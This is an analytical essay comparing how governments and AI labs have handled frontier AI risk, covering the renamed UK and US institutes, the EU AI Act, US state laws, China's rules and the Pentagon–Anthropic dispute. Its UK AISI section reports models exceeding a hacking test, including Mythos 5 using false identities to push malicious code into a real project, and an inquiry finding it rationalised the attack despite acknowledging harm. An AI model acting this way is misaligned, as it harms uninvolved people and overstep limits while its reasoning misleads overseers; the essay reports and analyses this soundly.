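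The government's description of AI risks broadened in the ten days after the announcement. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which the UK government published on 14 February, lists ways people could do harm with AI (weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse) but not the risk that a model might do harm by itself. Kyle included that risk on 24 February, both in his letter and in a statement to Parliament. He cited an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio and said that risks might come "from the models themselves". He added that the government must not ignore them and that the institute would be critical to work on these risks (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

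Kyle's staff may simply have shortened the press release, or somebody may have complained. Either way, Kyle raised the subject again in Parliament, which he had no need to do if he wanted to abandon it. In the same statement he said that American companies had "led the way in taking security risks seriously". That is an unusually direct view from a government on who had been more careful, though he was also courting those companies.

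Anthropic was one of them, and Kyle's announcement of the new name included an agreement with the company to explore how its AI could improve British public services. Khlaaf criticized the renaming on behalf of the AI Now Institute. She was worried about the renamed institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, because frontier models have security flaws that adversaries might use to extract sensitive data. She feared that superficial checks would clear such systems for military use too early, and she wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". The agreement with Anthropic lends some support to that last demand, because the government was exploring the use of AI from a company whose models its own institute had to evaluate.

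Khlaaf's complaint differs from the complaint that Britain had stopped caring about extinction. Kyle added fraud and child abuse to the institute's work, which moved it toward the present harms she thinks the field neglects, but he also moved it away from work on bias.

### Lutnick's "demonstrable risks"

Lutnick was much more hostile to the earlier approach. He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had long been a cover for censorship and regulation. He also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome" regulation of American technology by foreign governments, an unusual task for a laboratory that tests AI.

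Part of his complaint did not apply to the institute he renamed, which had worked through voluntary agreements with companies. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let it evaluate their major models, and that its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had stressed reducing the risks of models and marking AI-generated content. Its staff were also working on national security before 2025. The taskforce they had created under Biden covered nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks, and they said its aims included American leadership in AI.

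The most important phrase in Lutnick's statement is "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This focus is defensible because a small body can't study everything, and staff who test for a danger they can measure will learn more than staff who speculate. But some dangers can't be demonstrated until they have happened. In June 2025 an official could reasonably have said that nobody had shown an AI agent deceiving strangers in pursuit of its own task. Thirteen months later the British institute observed an agent doing this. Because the list of risks begins with "such as", CAISI can study this kind of deception now, but an institute limited to demonstrable risks will tend to start such work late.

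Paulo Carvao (2025), of Harvard's Kennedy School, argued that the change of name was deliberate, because "language is never neutral" when governments describe their institutions. He saw a shift in priorities from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. This fairly describes what Lutnick wanted, since Lutnick said much the same himself. It is a weaker prediction of what CAISI's scientists would do, because much of their work on weapons and cyberattacks carried over from the old institute.

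### What the institutes have done since

After it was renamed, UK AISI kept its access to models, went on publishing awkward findings, and continued its research into models that misbehave. This suggests that the new name did not mean it had abandoned safety. In October 2026 its home page still gave its purpose as helping governments make advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". The page featured a study in *Science* of how AI systems persuade people, and an estimate that the best openly available models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute "highly effective", citing the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found by testing models before release and its success in hiring technical people on government salaries.

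The American record is thinner. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes scientists working with the two companies to protect businesses from security risks, including malicious hackers. This work is useful, but it defends against people who misuse AI. CAISI also helped restore Anthropic's Fable 5 to the market in 2026. The two institutes still belong to the same international network, which has also dropped "Safety" from its name. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network finished its first guidance on testing in July 2026.

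The Trump administration has also partly reversed course. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, as WUSF's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports. The Congressional Research Service found that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked.

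### UK AISI's July 2026 test

The best evidence that UK AISI still works on alignment comes from its worst mistake, which it made in July 2026 while measuring how well seven models could hack into simulated networks. It had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and given the models open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

In 10 of 122 runs, models went beyond the task and acted against real people and organizations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took part in, and one was among 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged in its *Incident Report* (2026) that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and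 that this had depended on human vigilance.

The report acknowledges that institute staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Nobody had built real-time monitoring for the tests. The misconduct began on 25 July, and a general security alert caught it on 28 July, after which the team stopped every run within an hour. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the model to conclude wrongly that it couldn't finish the task without breaking its limits. This explains only part of the behavior, because the model also broke the limits in some runs where it had everything it needed.

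UK AISI published the report a week after the alert. It then suspended its riskiest hacking tests for about two months while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### The inquiry into the model's behavior

On 23 October the institute published a second inquiry, into why the model had behaved as it did. One possible innocent explanation was that Mythos 5 had taken the people it was targeting for characters in the exercise, since it had referred to them as "personas".

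Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. For each version, they let the model carry on with the task, using imitation tools that couldn't reach the internet, and separately asked it whether an attack would hurt anyone.

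After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked after answering that the attack would do harm, though less often.

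The innocent explanation therefore can't be the full account. The researchers hypothesize that the model engages in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion lets it continue. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

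This matters for oversight because someone who checks the model's reasoning for bad intentions will find an excuse there. The researchers acknowledge limitations in the results. They left one OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, out of this experiment because it was too aware of being in a simulation. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did better, but perhaps partly because it recognized an alignment test. Models would also normally get their constraints from a user's instructions, not from a summary.

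### What the incident is evidence of

The institute was studying a model that did harm while trying to complete a legitimate task, with no criminal involved. This is the risk "from the models themselves" that Kyle had mentioned to Parliament. A body that had narrowed its work to terrorists and fraudsters would only have fixed its network. The case also partly answers Khlaaf's worry about independence. Järviniemi and colleagues worked closely with Anthropic and agreed terms for sharing the records, yet they published findings in which Anthropic's model comes out worst. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared the same day, and both gave METR a role in reviewing such cases.

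The lapse still counts against the government. An institute whose job is to anticipate what new models might do gave one of them an open internet connection, with the model's safeguards off and nobody monitoring it. This put strangers at risk without their consent.

The labs have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had internet access by accident and had been told they had none. UK AISI opened the connection on purpose, which is worse, but it noticed within three days. Anthropic didn't find one of its cases, from January 2026, until August. It had missed that case in a first search of about 141,000 records, and later searched about 481 million. On this evidence, neither side was clearly the more careful tester.

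### Testing by permission

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on the labs' goodwill, an arrangement they think is under threat. The institute isn't asking for more power. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published eleven days before the inquiry, it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped that good practice worked out with companies would later become formal standards.

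It is sensible to give an institute no power to punish companies, because they are more open with an adviser than with an enforcer, and the institute may see more as a result. But the arrangement lasts only as long as the companies want it to. A lab that resented being embarrassed in public could withhold its next model, and no British official could order it to grant access. American officials are in much the same position, because Executive Order 14409 makes testing voluntary.

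## Binding laws in the EU, China and the US states

European officials can order a company to hand over a model for testing, which their British and American counterparts cannot do. The European Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents, make a company reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Laws are the best evidence that governments have taken AI risk seriously, because a lab can't repeal a statute the way it can rewrite its own safety framework. But some of that evidence is weaker than it looks, because lawmakers left the most important decisions to the companies.

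### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act has included duties for developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the general threshold in President Biden's revoked order. The developer of such a model must:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will reach the threshold
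- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its weights against theft

If a developer falls short, the Commission can restrict sales of the model in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

For the first year, until August 2026, the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under these rules (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It spent the year gathering information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Staffing may be a bigger problem than the delay. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and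 recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how a developer can meet its duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The safety chapter covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control.

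A signatory must write a safety framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office. It must also decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. This is a commitment to pause, and Anthropic signed it about seven months before dropping the pause commitment in its own policy. The European commitment is weaker than it sounds because each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. But if Anthropic went ahead with a model that failed those criteria, it would have to explain the decision to an official who could fine it.

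Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the Commission. They include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs said Europe was on the wrong path. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Mistral signed the Code, but the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that it had published no safety framework. The Code lets a company share its framework only with the AI Office, and requires it to publish a summary only where that would help to reduce risk. Mistral may have a framework that outsiders can't see, or its models may be too small for the safety chapter to apply. Either way, the European public learns less from the Code than Californians learn from their state's law.

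### The postponement of high-risk duties

Critics of the EU can point to the Digital Omnibus, an amendment the Commission proposed in November 2025. It delayed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the first sixteen months later than planned. The Commission argued that companies couldn't comply with unfinished technical standards.

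Lawfare notes that the delay doesn't affect the rules for frontier models, so it is weak evidence of how seriously the EU takes catastrophic risk. It does mark a retreat on the everyday harms that Khlaaf accuses the whole field of neglecting, although the same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people.

### Three American states

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July. That law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its heaviest duties don't begin until 2028.

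The states deliberately copied from one another. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They also define catastrophic risk the same way, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The last of these puts a version of the lab heads' 2023 warning into law. The definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

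Only three states have such laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere. Dougherty (2026) reports that legislators in the three states estimate their states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market.

### The laws and the labs' frameworks compared

| | Labs' own frameworks | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
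|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Voluntary | Goes to the AI Office under the Code; public summary where needed | Compulsory | Compulsory from 2027 | Compulsory from 2028 |
| Following it | Company mostly judges itself | Commission enforces the underlying duties | Fine for breaches | Fine for breaches | Fine for breaches |
| Loosening it | Allowed | Allowed, but the AI Office sees the changes | Allowed, with published reasons within 30 days | As in California | As in California |
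| Reporting incidents | Voluntary | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Rare; Anthropic has a yearly check on procedure | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Largest fine | None | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
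| Power to stop a release | The company's own | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | None | Only if the developer hasn't filed a disclosure statement | As in New York |

The row on loosening a framework is the most relevant to the labs' pause commitments. On 24 February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The law required Anthropic only to publish the new policy and its reasons for the change, which it did. A company can remove almost anything from its framework under SB 53, as long as it still has a framework and follows it.

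A company can also break the law by failing to follow its own framework, so promising more increases its legal risk. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a lab to replace "will" with "may consider". This incentive applies to every large developer, though there is no evidence that it caused Anthropic's rewrite, which the company explained in other ways.

Illinois's audit requirement is the clearest case of a state demanding more than the labs had offered. Every year, a developer must hire a competent outsider to check whether it has complied with the law, and must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, barred auditors from having a financial interest in the company or being paid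 according to the result.

Illinois auditors will judge compliance, though, not whether a model is safe. A company that writes a lax framework and follows it carefully should pass.

### Two small numbers

The New York law applies to companies starting at $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of that revenue. A company of that size takes in $1 million in about 17.5 hours, and one with $20 billion in annual revenue does so in 26 minutes.

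The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it grows with any company whose turnover exceeds €500 million and reaches €600 million at a turnover of €20 billion. In New York, by contrast, a company that would save $10 million by hiding an incident has no financial reason to report it, even if it is certain that the attorney general will find out.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than the one that became law. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Ha (2025) reports in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying by the tech industry.

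The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which mostly identifies their owners and contacts. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a licence, but the specific penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the fees owed. Companies will probably file anyway, because the damage to their reputations from openly defying a state government would be far worse than the fine. The Act's larger fines also matter mainly for reputation, because they officially establish that a company broke its word.

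### What companies have to report

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline, which is fifteen days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states count a "critical safety incident" if someone is hurt after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, or if a catastrophic risk does actual harm. They also count a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

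OpenAI's agents alarmed the industry when they hacked into Hugging Face, but California's rule for reporting such incidents may not have covered the hack. Nobody reported an injury, so OpenAI would have had to tell the state only if the agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes, and whether they did is debatable.

The protection for whistleblowers is stronger, though it covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), protects them if they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a serious danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

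A company would be unlikely to impose such a heavy burden on itself in its own whistleblowing policy. But the list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so Tomek Korbak's dealings with METR, which he says OpenAI gave as the reason for dismissing him, would not by themselves have counted under this rule.

### The charge that lawmakers copied the companies

The usual objection to counting these laws in governments' favor is that legislators only made compulsory what the labs were already doing. The legislators partly acknowledged this. In SB 53 they found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", and New York's legislators used nearly the same words. The Code of Practice also borrows from the labs, since its thresholds and safeguards follow the same pattern as theirs.

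The objection is right about where the method came from, but the laws still add something. The legislators also said that "not all developers" were reporting consistently enough, and the record supports them, since several companies that had promised frameworks in Seoul published them late or not at all. A legal duty is most useful against companies like these. A lab also now risks a fine if it misleads the public about whether it follows its own framework, unless it spoke in good faith.

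The failed bills are a better test because they show what legislators wanted when they tried to go beyond company practice. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to fully shut down their models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic won amendments, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

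The bill that New York's legislators passed in 2025 also banned releasing models with unreasonable risks, but the final law omits the ban. The enacted laws resemble company practice partly because companies and governors removed most provisions that differed from it. On this evidence, state legislators were more safety-conscious than most of the labs, while the governors were closer to the labs' position.

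Anthropic deserves some credit for endorsing SB 53 before Newsom signed it, but it didn't originate the bill. The California Legislature's analysis lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sources. Newsom defended the law as a model for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

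### China's filing rules

China has gone furthest in requiring companies to seek permission before they release a product. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

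A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and draws at least 1,000 of them, and the model must answer at least 90% of those acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list, and may refuse no more than 5% of those on a permitted list. The last limit stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

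This is a real barrier to release, and American states have nothing like it. But the 31 risks mostly concern what a chatbot says. The standard first lists threats to "socialist core values", such as subverting the state, then discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A model that is very good at planning cyberattacks could easily pass. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company uses only in its own research, where a dangerous system would first appear. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risk from such internal use.

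A Chinese national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework warns of catastrophic risks, including AI escaping human control and being used to make weapons. The safeguards it recommends are not binding and carry no penalties.

Even so, the state was ahead of its companies, so the claim that labs have been more safety-conscious than governments fails in China, at least for published commitments. None of the major Chinese labs had published a safety framework by mid-2026. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published the nearest equivalent in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. Perhaps Chinese companies see little point in setting public thresholds when officials decide what they may release.

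### Washington against the states

The US federal government is the best evidence for the claim that labs have been more safety-conscious than governments. It has passed no binding statute on frontier AI, and the White House has tried to stop the states from enforcing theirs. According to IAPP, a presidential order in December 2025 threatened states with Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. New York and Illinois went ahead with their laws anyway. Congress had been less willing than the president to block state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.

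In September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also reports that President Trump had called the issue a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had tremendous power over the companies.

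In his answer, Johnson ignores that the labs were asking for limits on all of them at once. His other reason, that a moratorium would give China the lead, is more serious, but several of the bills before him imposed no moratorium.

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills on AI. These are some of the main proposals on frontier safety:

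- **Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan**, a Republican and a Democrat in the House, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and would override state laws on AI development for three years.
- **Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal**, from the same two parties in the Senate, would set up a testing program in the Energy Department that covers loss of control.
- **Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran**, again one from each party, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

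Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The Senate draft would override state law, but it would replace the states' small fines with a power to stop a release, which no state has. A safety advocate could reasonably accept that trade. The Obernolte and Trahan bill offers much less. California already requires large developers to publish frameworks, and if the bill passed in 2027, its three-year override of state law would cover the date when Illinois is due to begin its audits. Roll Call reported that safety advocates criticized the draft when it came out in June for doing too little about advanced AI. All three states had already planned for a more useful kind of federal action by letting companies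 meet their incident-reporting duties through an equivalent federal standard, if one ever exists.

None of the proposals moved quickly. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone. The same day, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate than before but had no quick way to do so.

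The most drastic proposal came that month from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal department for AI. It goes further than any lab's framework has, and Congress hasn't passed it. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), in the magazine Reason, objects that the ban would reach systems people already use. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

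## Military use of frontier AI

The state laws on frontier AI don't cover the federal government's lawful activity, and the EU's AI Act exempts military systems. The Pentagon's use of frontier models therefore depends on its own policies, which it can rewrite, and on the terms companies attach when they sell to it. Most leading labs had loosened those terms by early 2025. A year later the Pentagon told its suppliers to drop any remaining restrictions on lawful uses. Anthropic refused to drop two, and the Pentagon labeled the company a risk to national security.

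### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

In November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

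The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows weapons that fire without a person approving each shot, though people often describe it as a ban. Senior officials can approve a fully autonomous weapon if they review it before development and again before the military fields it, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon kept this approach when it revised the directive in January 2023.

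The directive came nearly eleven years before the first lab safety framework. It works in much the same way and has the same weakness, which is that the organization it restrains can rewrite it.

### How the companies loosened their own rules

Google once had the strictest published rule on military use. In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google then published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. All the leading American labs that had such limits later relaxed them.

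| Company | Date | What it had ruled out | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024 | "Military and warfare" uses | Removed the general ban, but kept one on using its service to develop or use weapons |
| Meta | 4 November 2024 | "Military, warfare" uses of its Llama models | Made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors |
| Google | 4 February 2025 | Weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms | Removed the list |
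| Anthropic | 2024 to January 2026 | Some intelligence and cyber work, under its commercial policy | Allowed the Pentagon foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |

OpenAI and Meta loosened their limits on military use while Biden was president, so pressure from the Trump administration can't explain their decisions. When Google dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue, its leaders wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI. They may believe that, but the companies also wanted the business. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI won Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each.

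Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the US government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). US defense and intelligence agencies began using its model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and from March 2025 used Claude Gov, a version made for national security customers.

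Britain's renamed testing institute also has its partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory.

### The strategy of 9 January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's title for the secretary of defense), set out the Pentagon's current AI policy in a memo to senior officials and commanders (Department of War, 2026). Citing Executive Order 14179, President Trump's order on AI dominance, he told the armed forces to become "AI-first". Three of the memo's instructions relate directly to safety.

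Hegseth wanted the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. Cloud providers and the Pentagon had been testing each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They could still do so, but they would have to finish within 30 days.

He also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He wrote that the Pentagon should use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Under this rule, a company could still refuse to sell to the Pentagon, but it couldn't sell a model with conditions stricter than the law.

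Finally, Hegseth asked staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, and he might have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. But in a memo about AI models, most readers will take imperfect alignment to mean that models don't do what people intend. On that reading, he judged speed more important than one of the labs' main safety concerns.

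This judgment is understandable for a military leader, because if a rival's forces can find targets in minutes and his own take hours, waiting also leads to deaths. Amodei similarly argues that democracies need AI to defend themselves. But Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk and set up no way to learn whether he was wrong. He asked for measures of speed, use and impact on missions, but none that specifically counted errors or civilian deaths.

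He also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, and created a board that met monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy, so the board could apparently waive parts of it.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The dispute with Anthropic started before the memo, in the fall of 2025. The Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff access to commercial models, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

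Anthropic had different reasons for keeping each one:

- **Mass surveillance of Americans.** Amodei objected on principle. He pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine such scraps into a picture of anyone's life.
- **Fully autonomous weapons.** Amodei objected mainly that the models weren't reliable enough. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" one day, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

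The first refusal concerns civil liberties and has little to do with extinction risk. The second resembles a safety framework, since Anthropic meant it to last only until the technology and the safeguards were good enough.

Both of the disputed restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in either prohibited use.

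The Pentagon and Anthropic's underlying disagreement was about who would decide which military uses were allowed. In a court declaration made after the dispute began, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, commanders had good reason to dislike the arrangement. The court, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

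Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published a safety policy that dropped its earlier promise to pause. Hegseth called Claude's abilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would restrict its use in government work, or he might force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense.

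Amodei pointed out that the threats contradict each other, because one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other implies that its product is essential. He published his refusal on 26 February, saying that the company "cannot in good conscience accede".

### The designation

Trump announced the punishment on social media 73 minutes before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to defense.

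The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. It was narrower than Hegseth's post, covering the company's products in national security systems. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier Michael had signed the four-page memo that called Anthropic hostile and justified the designation. The email is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, since Michael was still trying to finalize a contract with the company.

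One concern in Michael's memo deserves an answer, which is that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a war. He cited a case in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about a military operation, identified in press reports in the court record as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic said the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. Anthropic also gave unrebutted evidence that it can't reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it.

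### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. Sam Altman said it contained the same two principles, human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance. But OpenAI had also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits differed in who controlled them. Under the contract language OpenAI published, its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon could remove much of that limit by revising its own policy, Directive 3000.09. Anthropic's restriction would have stayed in force regardless of the directive. A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI added stronger wording on the surveillance of Americans. xAI had also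 accepted the lawful-use standard, without a public dispute.

Amodei told Anthropic's staff in an internal memo, which leaked to The Information, that OpenAI's technical safeguards were "safety theater". OpenAI had just won business from Anthropic. It said it would run its own safeguards on the models it supplied. If those work, they could stop a forbidden use that Anthropic could have learned about only from the news.

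### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its actions under each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. In Washington, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined in April to suspend the designation made under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war. The panel upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

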